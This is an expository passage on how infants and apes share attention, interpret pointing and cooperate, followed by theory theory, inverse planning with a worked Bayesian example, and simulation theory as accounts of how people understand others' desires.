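Joint attention, as Tomasello uses the term, requires two people to look at the same thing and know together that they are doing so, like Ann and Bob with their candle. Tomasello (2022), in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, describes a test of whether apes do this. An earlier experiment had found that apes stayed closer to a partner after watching the same video than after watching different ones. In the new experiment, an ape came into a room where a human was watching a video, and the human looked at the ape either just as it started or at another time. From a glance at the start, the ape could learn that the human knew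 they were both watching. The timing of the glance made no difference to how close the apes later chose to be, whereas children chose to be closer to someone who had looked at them at the right moment.

Infants seem to want joint attention for its own sake. At about twelve months they point at things they don't want. They want the adult to look back and forth between them and the object and say something enthusiastic about it, and they are not satisfied if the adult only looks at the object or only smiles at them. Even when they do want the object, getting it may not be enough. In one experiment, when infants asked for a toy horse, the adult handed it over but apologized for not having a cow. The infants often repeated the request although they already had the toy, apparently because they wanted the adult to understand which one they had meant.

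Tomasello and his colleagues saw nothing like this in three young human-raised chimpanzees, which never held up an object just to show it to someone. But the infants' behaviour shows that sharing an attitude need not come before understanding. The infant who points at a passing dog doesn't yet know whether the adult shares her excitement, and is trying to get him interested.

### What a pointing finger means

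A father points at his daughter's backpack on the kitchen counter. He may mean that it is time for her homework, or that she should look there for her keys. If he has told her every day for two weeks to take it off the counter, she will know what he wants. *Infants use shared experience to interpret pointing gestures* (Liebal, Behne and colleagues, 2009) tested whether infants who are just starting to talk can use what they have done with someone to work out what that person means by pointing.

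Twenty-four eighteen-month-olds each did a puzzle with an adult, who couldn't find the last piece and left the room. Each infant then played a tidying game with a second adult, tossing objects into a basket. The first adult then came back, and one of the adults pointed at an orange cardboard triangle on the floor and said "Oh, there!" The triangle could have been the missing puzzle piece or one more thing to tidy up. Most infants put it in the puzzle if their puzzle partner had pointed, and in the basket if their tidying partner had. A judge who watched the recordings without knowing who had played which game couldn't tell which activity any of the gestures referred to.

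These infants had just been tidying, so those who took the triangle to the puzzle had to switch activities. Twenty-four 14-month-olds did not distinguish between the adults. Liebal and colleagues suspected that two new games and two people were too much for the younger infants to remember, so they tried a simpler test with 30 infants of each age. The infants tidied up with one adult, and then either that adult or another, who had not joined in, pointed at a new object. Each infant was tested both ways.

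| Age | Put the object in the basket when the tidying partner pointed | Put it in the basket when the other adult pointed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 11 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| 18 months | 14 of 30 | 8 of 30 |

No infant tidied the object up only for the adult who had not joined in. But 35 of the 60 didn't tidy it up for either adult, perhaps because someone coming into the room had distracted them. The result therefore depends on the twelve who treated the two adults differently. The infants might also have just associated one adult with the basket. Liebal and colleagues think this unlikely, since both adults were in the room whenever one of them pointed. They also cite an experiment in which an adult asked vaguely for one of several objects. Infants handed over the one they had shared with her in a special way, but not if they had only watched her explore it alone.

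Apes usually do badly at a simpler pointing task. A human hides food in one of several containers and then points to the right one. Apes often look where the finger is pointing but don't conclude that the food is there, whereas infants looking for a hidden toy manage this by fourteen months. Tomasello argues that the infant understands the game as a joint one, in which she looks for the toy and the adult helps her find it. Some apes succeed when the finger is within about ten centimetres of the container, but he suspects they take it for a hand reaching for the food.

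This may depend partly on what apes expect from others. Brian Hare and Tomasello gave chimpanzees competitive and cooperative versions of the same food-finding task, and the chimpanzees did much better when competing. Chimpanzees can evidently learn something about food from what others do, but they may not expect anyone to tell them where it is.

### Helping is not yet acting together

Helping someone also requires understanding his goal, and people start helping at a young age. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, put 24 eighteen-month-olds in ten situations with a man they had just met. In five of these he had a problem, and in the other five something similar happened but caused him no problem. For example, he might drop a marker by accident and fail to reach it, or throw it on the floor on purpose. He might bump into the closed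 doors of a cabinet while trying to put magazines inside, or while trying to put them on top.

In six of the ten tasks, the infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man had a problem. Twenty-two of the 24 helped at least once, although he never rewarded or praised them. They usually helped within ten seconds, before he had looked at them or said anything about his difficulty.

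Three young chimpanzees faced similar problems with a keeper they knew well. Each had 13 chances to fetch things she was reaching for, and they did so 5, 10 and 9 times. When she showed no sign of wanting the objects, they fetched them 0, 3 and 0 times. They did not help reliably with cabinets or other obstacles, perhaps because they couldn't tell what she needed. A year later, *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees and young children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) found that chimpanzees living in larger, semi-free groups helped a stranger as much as infants did, whether or not they got a reward. They also helped other chimpanzees get food. The wish to help is therefore not unique to humans, though infants may recognise more kinds of problem.

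Helping also differs from having a joint goal. The infant who opens the cabinet may not care about the magazines or expect the man to do anything for her.

### When a partner stops

Partners with a joint goal expect each other to carry on. Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, used this expectation to look for joint goals in 32 children, half aged eighteen months and half aged two years. The children did four two-person activities with an adult. In one, the child and adult held opposite sides of a small trampoline and bounced a wooden block on it. In another, one of them pushed up a cylinder and held it there while the other took out a toy. Partway through, the adult stopped and only looked at the child for fifteen seconds.

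When their adult partner stopped, every child tried at least once to get him to continue, by pointing at the equipment, pushing it towards him, or saying something like "Man, lift it". None of the three chimpanzees in the study ever did this. Tomasello and Moll (2010), in *The Gap is Social*, report that the chimpanzees had worked quite well with their human partner on tasks that involved getting something out, such as food, but took no interest in the social games. Tomasello and Moll conclude that the chimpanzees had never had a joint goal with her, since they did not ask her to go on even when they were hungry.

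Inviting the adult back was the children's main response in an average of only 22 per cent of the interruptions at eighteen months and 38 per cent at two years. They were about as likely to wait, to try to do the task alone, or to lose interest. A child who wants the block to bounce also has a reason to prod the adult even if she sees him only as a means of making it bounce. Tomasello replies that, in a later experiment, children tried to bring back a partner even when they could have played the game alone. As of 2022, nobody had tried that experiment with apes.

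A different experiment gives better evidence of commitment. Two chimpanzees worked together for food, but one could get her share halfway through. She almost always took it and left. When children did the same task, the child who got her reward early put off enjoying it and kept working until her partner had one too.

Chimpanzees partly understand a partner's role. Most chimpanzees who had both of the tools a pair needed handed their partner the right one. But in a harder task, chimpanzees who had already played one role learned the other no faster than beginners, whereas children benefited from the experience.

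Bonobos have sometimes tried to get a human to resume a game, but in one of these studies they did not do the same with other bonobos. Tomasello infers that apes need an unusually able and willing partner. But toddlers have a similar limitation. In a commentary on the 2005 paper, Brownell, Nichols and Svetlova reported little sign that toddlers understand or want collaboration with other toddlers until they are about two or older. Adults may provide much of the coordination in the earlier games.

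### Hunting chimpanzees and grooming bonobos

The primatologist Christophe Boesch accused Tomasello and colleagues of ignoring what chimpanzees do in the wild. *Joint cooperative hunting among wild chimpanzees* (Boesch, 2005) describes how chimpanzees in the Taï forest hunt monkeys. A driver pushes the monkeys in one direction, blockers climb trees to stop them scattering, a chaser runs after them, and an ambusher gets ahead and closes the trap. The chimpanzees took these complementary roles in 77 per cent of the 274 group hunts his team followed, and individuals sometimes changed roles during a hunt.

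Boesch argues that selfish hunters would not behave like this. Drivers make only 1 per cent of the captures and get about a third as much meat as the animal that catches the monkey. Chimpanzees that follow the hunt from the ground make 81 per cent of the captures. If each chimpanzee wanted only to get as much meat as possible, all of them should wait on the ground or try to be the ambusher, who also does well. Boesch compares the chimpanzees to footballers, who defend their goal because they want their team to win.

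Tomasello and Moll think each chimpanzee simply takes the best position still open. Once others have gone ahead of the monkey, chasing it may be the best remaining chance of getting any meat. It is also hard to tell what the meat is a reward for, because a hunter's role tends to vary with his age and rank. Boesch claims only that the hunts are compatible with a joint goal, and they seem compatible with Tomasello and Moll's account too.

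An experiment suggests how such hunts might start. Two chimpanzees were each eating raisins when bananas appeared that they could get only by leaving the raisins and working together. Usually one set off and the other followed. They succeeded less often when a barrier made it hard to see each other, yet they never called or gestured over it before leaving their raisins, whereas children often did. This fits Tomasello's view that chimpanzees join in what others have started without first agreeing on a goal. But chimpanzees who have hunted together for years might know what the group is doing and need no signal.

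Raphaela Heesen and colleagues interrupted bonobos by calling one of them by name or making sounds that suggested food was coming. Bonobos that had been grooming a partner were more likely to resume than those that had been grooming themselves or playing alone, and partners sometimes gestured or called to each other as they started again. The researchers took this as a sign of joint commitment.

Tomasello replies that the bonobos may simply prefer company. Studies of children use a stricter comparison, in which every child plays with a partner but only some have explicitly agreed to play together. Children who have made this agreement protest if their partner leaves without a word, and they excuse themselves or ask permission if they want to leave. Tomasello wants to see such behaviour in apes before he attributes commitment to them, though he admits it will be hard to find in animals without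 language.

His standard is close to Gilbert's, since it depends on obligation. On Bratman's account, two bonobos who want to groom each other, and signal to each other to resume, would come nearer to having a joint intention. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what to call joint, and more observations of grooming will not settle that part.

More recent work suggests that apes can notice when a partner lacks information. Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye (2025) found that bonobos pointed to a hidden treat more often when their human partner had not seen where it was. This narrows the gap Tomasello describes, since he had stressed how rarely chimpanzees tell each other where a needed tool is. But the bonobos received the treat once the human had found it, so they may have been informing their partner only to get food. That is different from pointing at a dog because it is interesting.

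### How it might have evolved

In later work, Tomasello divides the evolution of shared intentionality into two steps. Early humans first formed joint goals with particular partners, mainly to get food. Later, whole groups developed collective intentionality, which includes norms and institutions that members recognise even if they have never met each other. Collective intentionality lets a hired waiter know what to do in a stranger's house. Tomasello and colleagues had already suggested a similar order in children, who take part in joint activities soon after their first birthday but understand institutions such as money and marriage only later.

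It is less clear why infants show these abilities years before they can hunt or gather. Tomasello and Iván González-Cabrera suggested that the reason is cooperative breeding, in which adults help care for children who aren't their own. Infants who were good at sharing feelings and attention would have attracted more care. On this view, shared intentionality arose when infants' wish to share emotions combined with the understanding of intentions that all great apes have.

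Planer (2023), in *Cooperative Breeding and the Evolutionary Origins of Shared Intentionality*, doubts that these ingredients are enough. To share attention, an infant must have some idea of what the other person thinks about the infant's thoughts, and there is little evidence that other apes can do this. Tomasello (2022) says much the same about apes, which makes the objection harder to answer. Planer also asks why adults would have responded to infants' efforts before adults found such sharing rewarding. He proposes that the abilities first evolved in adults who foraged together, and that cooperative breeding later caused them to develop at a younger age.

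Planer's order of events avoids both problems, though it is hard to see what evidence could confirm it. In 2022 Tomasello himself suggested a possible account based on foraging. The results of the experiments with children don't depend on which account is right.

### What partners need to have in common

A joint activity makes it easier to understand a partner because it rules out most of what he might otherwise mean. In the experiment with the orange triangle, the infants knew almost nothing about the two adults' characters or values, but they could often tell what an adult meant from the game they had been playing together. The guest can interpret the host's nod in the same way, and she also knows her own part and roughly what he will need next.

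People need a common goal to act jointly, and each must be willing to do their part and help the other if necessary. They do not need the same values. Even rivals can act jointly, as chess players do when they take turns, keep to the rules and put back a piece that someone's sleeve has knocked over. They want opposite results, but both want to play. Tomasello and colleagues allow for mixed cases of this kind, including people who collaborate reluctantly because they would rather be doing something else.

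The guest and the host may even want the table by the window for different reasons. As with the wine spilt on the cloth, the difference matters only when something happens that their common goal doesn't cover. If the table is slightly too wide for the doorway, she may not know whether he would rather scratch the table or the door frame. But she can ask him, and because they are moving it together, he has a good reason to tell her.

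## Do people understand others by applying a theory?

People often have no time to ask what someone else is trying to do. A guest sees her host look up at the sky, frown and start carrying cushions in from the balcony, so she picks up the last two and follows him. She has concluded that he expects rain and wants to keep the cushions dry. According to theory theory, she reached this conclusion by applying general knowledge about how minds work, much as she might use general knowledge about weather to predict rain from the clouds. If so, she doesn't need to care about the cushions herself, only to know how people behave when they want something.

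### What the theory contains

The theory that people supposedly use has a few central principles. People generally believe what they see. They generally do what they believe will get them what they want, and they are pleased if it works and upset if it doesn't. The principle about action is the most important. Philosophers call reasoning of this form a practical syllogism, and as a law it looks like this:

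> If a person wants G, and believes that doing A will bring about G, then, other things being equal, the person will do A.

For the host, G is dry cushions and A is carrying them indoors. The principle about perception explains why he expects rain, since he has just looked at the sky.

*Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs* (Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues, 2022) describes how an observer uses the law in reverse. A woman wants more oxygen in the room and believes that opening the window will let some in, so she opens it. Someone watching works back from the open window to her desire and belief. If asked why she did it, he will probably say only "because she wanted some air". He can leave out her belief because everyone knows that opening a window lets in air.

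The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) explains why philosophers call this knowledge a theory. Nobody can see a desire, so an observer who explains behaviour by desires and beliefs is doing what physicists do when they explain a track in a detector by an electron. In the 1950s Wilfrid Sellars imagined ancestors who could describe only one another's behaviour, until a man called Jones suggested that silent inner episodes, rather like speech, cause what people do. David Lewis, whose work on convention influenced Clark, later argued that words like "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from their place in a network of platitudes, such as the law about action.

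Some theory theorists think the law describes real states inside people's heads. Daniel Dennett thinks it is only a convenient way of predicting what people will do, and that its usefulness is no reason to think anything in the brain corresponds neatly to "wanting the cushions dry". Either way, the guest can use the law to decide whether to help.

The law works equally well whether the desired goal G is dry cushions, wet cushions or the downfall of a rival, and whether or not the observer wants G too. So if people understand each other by applying this law, they should be able to understand someone whose values they don't share, as long as they have some other way to find out what that person wants.

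### Where people might get it

Theory theorists disagree about how people acquire the theory. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman think children work it out for themselves, using much the same methods as scientists. Children start with a simple theory of mind, notice cases that don't fit, and revise it. The best-known revision happens at about four, when most children start to understand that a belief can be false. In the usual test, a child watches a doll put a marble in a basket and go away. Someone moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where the doll will look for it. Most three-year-olds say the box, because that is where the marble is.

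Others, including Jerry Fodor, Alan Leslie and Peter Carruthers, think the theory is built into a mental module, a specialised mechanism that deals only with minds. Many of them think it is innate and that experience only triggers or tunes it. They have to explain why three-year-olds fail the marble test if they already have the concept of belief. According to Leslie, German and Polizzi (2005), the module generates several possible beliefs, always including the true one, and a second process selects the true one by default. To pass the test, the child has to suppress this default. Children find the test much harder if the character wants to avoid the object, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the reasoning the test requires rather than from the concept of belief.

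Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, argues that a lack of self-control can't explain why social and linguistic factors also affect the age at which children pass the task. He still believes in an innate theory, but thinks children also need to develop the conversational skills to understand what the experimenter is asking.

Cecilia Heyes explains the influence of language and company differently. She agrees that adults have a specialised mechanism for thinking about minds, but thinks they acquire it from their culture, as they do the ability to read. Print is too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for reading it, yet practised readers recognise words quickly and effortlessly. If mindreading is similar, people in some cultures may have a different theory of mind or use one less.

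These differences affect how well people could understand unfamiliar values. Fodor's modules are closed off from most of what a person knows, which makes them fast. But the guest uses what she knows about this host, including that he dislikes waste and is proud of his cushions. A module could supply the general law, but she would have to get his likes and dislikes from elsewhere. Gopnik and Wellman's account allows a child to learn both the law and how much people's desires vary. Some evidence suggests that children do have to learn that desires vary.

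### Crackers and broccoli

Babies who hand an adult a toy may only be responding to an outstretched hand. In *Early Reasoning About Desires*, Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) tested whether very young children can work out what someone wants when nothing she is doing at that moment shows it and the children themselves want something else. They offered 159 children, aged 14 or 18 months, a bowl of Goldfish crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli, and 93 per cent preferred the crackers.

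The experimenter then tasted both foods. With half the children she acted delighted by the crackers and disgusted by the broccoli, and with the other half she did the opposite. She avoided words like "yummy", which some children might not know, and said things like "Eww! Crackers!" Then she held out her hand exactly midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?" The table includes only the children who gave her something.

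| Age | Gave the food she liked, when she liked crackers | Gave the food she liked, when she liked broccoli |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 13 of 18 | 1 of 8 |
| 18 months | 22 of 29 | 18 of 26 |

The younger children gave her crackers whichever food she had shown she liked. Most of the older ones gave her broccoli if she had liked the broccoli. The change seems to be quite sudden. When her taste differed from theirs, half of the younger 18-month-olds still made the mistake, but only 8 per cent of those over about 18 months and one week did.

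A few children offered her some food and then snatched it back. Among the 18-month-olds, this happened only with crackers, and only when she wanted crackers too. They apparently knew what she wanted but were unwilling to give it up.

Repacholi and Gopnik considered whether the older children simply wanted to see the experimenter's happy face again. They doubted this because the children found her disgust more entertaining. A bigger weakness is that 55 of the 81 younger children gave her nothing, and this was more common when she liked broccoli. The figure of seven mistakes out of eight therefore comes from a small and perhaps unusual group.

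*Learning to reason about desires* (Doan, Denison and colleagues, 2015) repeated the test with more children under 18 months, always with an experimenter who liked the food the child did not. Of 55 infants aged 14 to 17 months, 15 gave her the food she liked, 34 gave her the other food and six gave nothing. In a second group, nine of 29 gave her the food she liked. So the younger children's mistake looks real, though less common than the first experiment suggested. These experiments did not include 18-month-olds, so they don't confirm that children of that age pass the test.

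Doan and colleagues, who included Gopnik, also tried to correct infants' mistake. They suspected that infants first assume everyone likes the same things because this is simple and usually true (most people do like pizza more than lima beans). If so, infants should change their minds when they see enough people disagree. Forty infants who had failed the test watched two adults react to toys and one of them react to more food. For half the infants, the adults liked different toys and the one who tasted the food disagreed with the infant. For the other half, everyone liked the same things.

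Immediately afterwards, seven of the 20 infants in each group passed a new test. The next day, 15 of the 20 who had seen people disagree passed, compared with seven of the 20 who had not. Infants who had learned only to hand over the opposite of what they liked would have given the wrong food to an adult who shared their taste. In a further experiment with such an adult, 13 of 20 trained infants gave her the right food. They had therefore probably not learned this rule, though 13 out of 20 is not reliably better than guessing.

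Gopnik and Wellman's account predicts this, since the infants seem to have revised an assumption after seeing evidence against it. But the groups were small, and nobody had predicted that the training would work only on the second day. Doan and colleagues suggest that the infants needed one more example or a night's sleep.

It is also unclear how much 18-month-olds use this understanding outside the laboratory. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, a questionnaire for parents, asks whether the child understands that other people might like broccoli even if the child doesn't. Judging by the parents' answers, half of children understand this by about 28 months and three quarters by about 32 months, but parents may not notice the ability when it first appears. Other researchers have found that two-year-olds let their own desires guide their predictions of what someone else will do.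 *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children* illustrates this with a story about a character who loves swimming. Two-year-olds correctly predict that he will go swimming, but the research suggests that a child who hated swimming would get it wrong.

### Wanting something bad

Even a child who hands over the broccoli may not understand that desires are subjective. She may think that broccoli is good for adults and crackers are good for children, just as rotten meat is good for hyenas. Josef Perner and others have argued that until about age four, children explain actions by what is worth doing, without any concept of how things seem to the person acting. On this view, children should come to understand desires and false beliefs at the same time.

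Schünemann and colleagues chose wicked desires because they wanted ones that a child could not explain in this way. If one child wants to push another off a swing, the result is good only from the pusher's point of view and bad by any standard the listener accepts. In earlier studies, children under four tended to say that the pusher would be sad afterwards, even though she had got what she wanted. But predicting her feelings requires more than recognising her desire, so Schünemann and colleagues asked children directly what a character had wanted.

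Young children found this easier than saying what a character falsely believed. They did no worse with wicked desires than with harmless ones, and those who did well on desires were not more likely to do well on beliefs. These results count against Perner's view. Children can apparently attribute to someone a desire that conflicts with their own values, not just one that differs from their own tastes. However, the children only had to report a desire, and inferring one from someone's actions may be harder.

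### Going the shortest way

Infants may make sense of actions before they know anything about desires. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), by Gergely Csibra and György Gergely, opens with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. One answer, that it wanted to be on the other side, refers to the chicken's mind. The other, that it crossed to get to the other side, refers only to a result. Csibra and Gergely think that one-year-olds explain actions in the second way, and call this the teleological stance.

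In their experiments, infants watched a cartoon in which a ball jumped over a barrier to reach another ball. Once the infants were used to this, the barrier disappeared. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, and they looked longer if the ball kept jumping than if it rolled straight across, even though the jump was familiar and the straight path was new. They seem to have expected the ball to reach its goal in the most efficient way the surroundings allowed, rather than simply to move as it had before. By nine months, infants can form this expectation about shapes that have no face or hands.

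Infants might only expect things to take the shortest path, but a study described in *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) suggests they expect something more general. Infants saw an adult switch on a light by touching it with her head. They were more likely to copy this if her hands had been free than if they had been occupied. Using her head when her hands were free was needlessly awkward, so she must have had a reason. Still, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues think that further experiments need to compare path length, time and effort directly before anyone can conclude that infants have a general idea of cost.

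*Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* reports that infants of seven to twelve months may not see an inefficient action as having a goal at all. If a shape takes a pointless detour, they don't seem to treat the place where it ends up as its goal. Efficiency therefore helps them identify goals as well as predict movements.

Infants can apply the same standard of efficiency to people working together. In *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*, Mascaro and Csibra (2022) showed cartoons of cooperating characters to 32 infants aged 14 months. In the most important comparison, each character acted efficiently on its own, but the infants looked longer when the characters' combined actions wasted effort.

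To do this, an infant only has to assume that the ball won't go to unnecessary trouble. She doesn't have to want what it "wants". The same assumption also helps us understand people with unfamiliar values, because it shows how much they will put up with to get something.

### Working back from a choice

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues build a more complete theory from this assumption. They propose that people expect others to choose whatever brings the greatest reward after costs, and that they use this expectation to infer the rewards and costs behind a choice. The theory is meant to describe how people think others choose, and it can be useful even though real choices are often less sensible.

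In one of their experiments, five-year-olds saw a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies when the cookies were nearer. The children said the puppet preferred crackers, which it had chosen when the distances were the same. If they had just counted choices, they would have thought it liked both equally. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and another liked them equally. When the crackers were on a high box and the cookies on a low one, both puppets took the cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

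This reasoning has a mathematical form called inverse planning. Planning starts from a goal and finds an action that will achieve it. An observer who sees the action can reason in the opposite direction by using Bayes's rule:

> P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal | action) is how likely the observer should think a goal is after seeing the action. It is proportional to P(action | goal) multiplied by P(goal). P(action | goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to act that way, and P(goal), called the prior, is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The observer calculates this product for every goal she is considering, then scales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

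Suppose a stranger walks past a tea stall and buys coffee from a stall further on. Getting tea takes 1 unit of effort and getting coffee takes 3. On the same scale, the stranger's preferred drink is worth 5 to him and the other is worth 1. People don't always choose the better option, so suppose the probability of each choice is proportional to exp(0.5 × net value), where the net value is what the drink is worth minus the effort of getting it.

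| If the stranger prefers | Net value of coffee | Net value of tea | Probability of choosing coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73 |
| Tea | 1 − 3 = −2 | 5 − 1 = 4 | e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e²) = 0.047 |

An observer who at first thinks both preferences equally likely calculates 0.73 × 0.5 for coffee and 0.047 × 0.5 for tea. Coffee's share of the total is 94 per cent, which is her new estimate of the probability that he prefers coffee. If the stalls had been equally close, at a cost of 1 each, the same choice would have raised her estimate to only 88 per cent, so the longer walk makes the choice more informative. If he had stopped at the tea stall instead, she would be only 78 per cent sure that he prefers tea, because someone who prefers coffee might also stop there to save himself the walk.

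Another observer loves tea and assumes that most people are like her, so she initially puts the chance that the stranger prefers coffee at only 10 per cent. Someone who prefers coffee is about 15 times as likely to choose it as someone who doesn't, so after seeing him choose it once, she should raise her estimate to 63 per cent. If he chooses it again the next day, she should raise it to 96 per cent. Her own taste affects her initial estimate but has little effect on her estimate after she has seen him choose coffee twice.

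The calculation assumes that each choice is separate evidence about his taste. If he goes to the far stall because his sister works there, the second visit adds almost nothing. The starting point also matters more when it is extreme. An observer who gives coffee a 1 per cent chance reaches only 14 per cent after one choice and 71 per cent after two, and one who thinks nobody could prefer coffee will never change her mind. The infants who handed over crackers may have been close to this position, since they had seen the experimenter enjoy the broccoli and still acted as if nobody could want it.

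So someone can use this method to discover a preference she doesn't share, but only if she can think of it as a possibility. She also has to be right about the costs. If she imagines that the stranger finds walking as tiresome as she does, when he actually enjoys it, she will overestimate how much he likes coffee. The same behaviour can fit many combinations of desires, beliefs and costs, which limits what anyone can learn from behaviour alone.

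### How well it matches human judgments

In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested inverse planning by showing adults simple animations in which a figure moved around obstacles towards one of three marked places. At various points, the participants judged which place it was heading for. The researchers also calculated the probability of each goal with Bayes's rule, assuming that the figure would usually take an efficient path. These probabilities closely followed the participants' ratings. In the first experiment, the version of the calculation that fitted best allowed the figure to change its goal along the way, so people apparently don't assume that others stick to one goal.

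*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) tested preferences more directly. The researchers used the same exponential rule as in the example of the stalls, and assumed that an option's value is the sum of the values of the things in it. In their first experiment, participants saw 47 choices that other people had made, for example between bags of sweets, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet, X.

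Participants thought the strongest evidence that a person liked X was choosing X alone when the person could have had A, B, C or D alone. Taking a bag of X, A, B and C over a bag with only D in it was much weaker evidence. Bayes's rule predicts this because almost anyone would take four sweets over one, whatever they thought of X. The model's predictions generally agreed with the participants' rankings.

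Earlier psychologists had tried to explain such judgments with a list of separate clues, such as whether the chosen option has something the others lack and how many things the person gave up. Jern and colleagues object that nobody has a complete list, or a rule for what to do when the clues conflict. In their model, the clues and their relative importance follow from one assumption about how people choose. In their second experiment, based on a 1974 study, participants judged which of two choices was better evidence of a preference. The model predicted their answers, including one result that earlier accounts could not explain. In the third experiment, participants did not expect people to make the best choice every time, which supports using a rule that allows for mistakes.

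These experiments show that people are good at judging what a choice reveals, but they show less about how an observer's own taste influences that judgment. Jern and colleagues gave participants no information about how attractive the items were, and the model started with the same expectations for all of them. If the sweets had been liquorice and chocolate, participants might have begun with strong views about which one a normal person would want.

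Close agreement with the model doesn't prove that people do the calculation either. They may use a quicker method that usually gives the same answers. Bayes's rule also doesn't specify how an observer works out P(action | goal). She might apply a general principle about how people choose, or she might imagine wanting coffee and see whether she would walk to the far stall, as simulation theorists think.

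### A theory that nobody can state

The most common objection to theory theory is that people can't say what their theory is. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out in 1989 that even philosophers had done badly at writing down its laws. It would be strange for adults to be unable to state laws they had used every day since childhood.

The law about action shows how hard it is. A guest may want her host to clear the table and believe that he would do it if she shouted at him. She doesn't shout, so "other things being equal" has to cover her manners, her affection for him and the option of asking nicely. It also has to cover people who are too tired to act, who forget, or who have a better plan. Each exception has its own exceptions, since some polite guests would shout if there were a fire. Like Searle's assumptions about cutting grass and serving steak, the list has no obvious end. A complete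 theory would have to be vast, and it is hard to see how a four-year-old could have learned it.

Theory theorists reply that the knowledge is tacit. Most English speakers say "a big red bus" and notice at once that "a red big bus" sounds wrong, but few can state the rule they follow. Linguists still argue about the rules of English grammar, which children use without difficulty. If people can know a grammar this way, they may know a theory of mind this way too.

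The comparison with grammar answers the first part of the objection by showing that people's inability to state a theory is poor evidence that they don't have one. That inability isn't evidence that they do have one either, and a theory nobody can state is hard to test. The best evidence that people have a theory would be mistakes that make sense only if they are following a false principle. Infants who give crackers to a woman who likes broccoli may be applying the false principle that everyone likes the same food, but an infant with no theory who just consulted her own taste would make the same mistake.

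Inverse planning partly answers the complaint about the theory's size. One rule about rewards and costs covers the puppets, the sweets and the stalls, and comparing the two replaces many of the exceptions. The guest doesn't shout because the embarrassment and hurt feelings would far outweigh the reward of a clear table. The theory can then be short enough that a child could plausibly learn it or be born with it.

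But the observer still has to estimate the rewards and costs. In the example of the stalls, we simply assumed that the favourite drink was worth 5. An observer who has watched hundreds of people buy drinks can make a reasonable estimate, but she has probably seen far fewer people discover, as the doorbell rings, that their unpaid bills are still on the table. A theory theorist has to suppose that she works out how much the host will mind from some generalisation about pride, debt and visitors, though it might be easier for her to imagine how she would feel if the bills were her own.

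## Do people understand others by simulating them?

According to simulation theory, people often understand each other by running their own mental processes on the other person's situation. For example, a guest sees her host's unpaid bills on the table just as the doorbell rings. She imagines that the bills are hers and that her own friends are at the door, feels a twinge of embarrassment, and slides the bills into a drawer. She may do this without having any general view about how people feel when visitors see their debts.

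David Hume and Adam Smith had a similar idea in the eighteenth century, which they called sympathy. The modern theory dates from 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal separately proposed it as an alternative to theory theory. Alvin Goldman defended it in 1989. If they are right, the guest uses her own mind to work out what the host wants, and her own values could easily influence her answer.

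### Calculating and flying a model

Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, use the example of an aeroplane to explain the difference between the two theories. An engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed can calculate the answer from its specifications and a textbook of aerodynamics. She can also build a model, put it in a wind tunnel and watch. She needs a little theory to build it, since she has to know which properties of the plane to copy, but she doesn't need to know why the model behaves as it does.

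Someone testing a model plane in a wind tunnel would gain nothing by only imagining the test, because her imagination would have to rely on what she already knew about planes. But someone who imagines another person can experiment on a real mind, her own. Normally her beliefs and desires go into a decision-making system, which passes its decisions on to the systems that control movement. To simulate someone, she takes the decision-making system "off-line" by disconnecting it from the systems that control movement, and feeds it pretend beliefs and desires. She then treats the resulting decision as a prediction of what the other person will do.

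Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, quotes an example in which Gordon predicts his own behaviour by pretending to hear footsteps in the basement and asking himself what to do now. Only the footsteps are pretended, while his belief that they must be an intruder's and his sense of how awful that would be are real. Goldman adds that simulating another person works if the simulator starts from similar mental states and the same kind of process then operates in both people, even if the simulator doesn't know what that process is.

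The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more exact definition. An imagined decision simulates a real one if the two are alike in important ways and the imagined one comes from the same kind of mental mechanism, used for a different purpose. Both conditions are needed. Someone who knew everything about vision might construct a mental picture of a banana by pure reasoning, but she would be using a theory, even if the picture were accurate. Someone who uses her visual system to picture the Golden Gate Bridge is not simulating a friend who is looking at a banana.

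There is good evidence that people reuse their visual system when they picture things. Some patients with brain damage fail to notice the left half of what is in front of them, and they also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. There is little direct evidence that people form imaginary beliefs with the same machinery that forms their real ones. Simulation theorists argue mainly that a second mechanism would have been unlikely to evolve when the first could be reused.

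### From an imagined decision to a judgment

In Goldman's 2006 account, reading someone's mind by simulation has three stages. Suppose the host himself notices the bills, and the guest wonders what he will do. First, she imagines believing that visitors are about to walk in and wanting to impress them, and her decision-making system produces an imagined decision to hide the bills. Next, she introspects, noticing the state she is now in and recognising it as a decision. Finally, she attributes this decision to the host. The simulation is over by the end of the first stage, but she reads his mind only in the last, when she forms a judgment about him.

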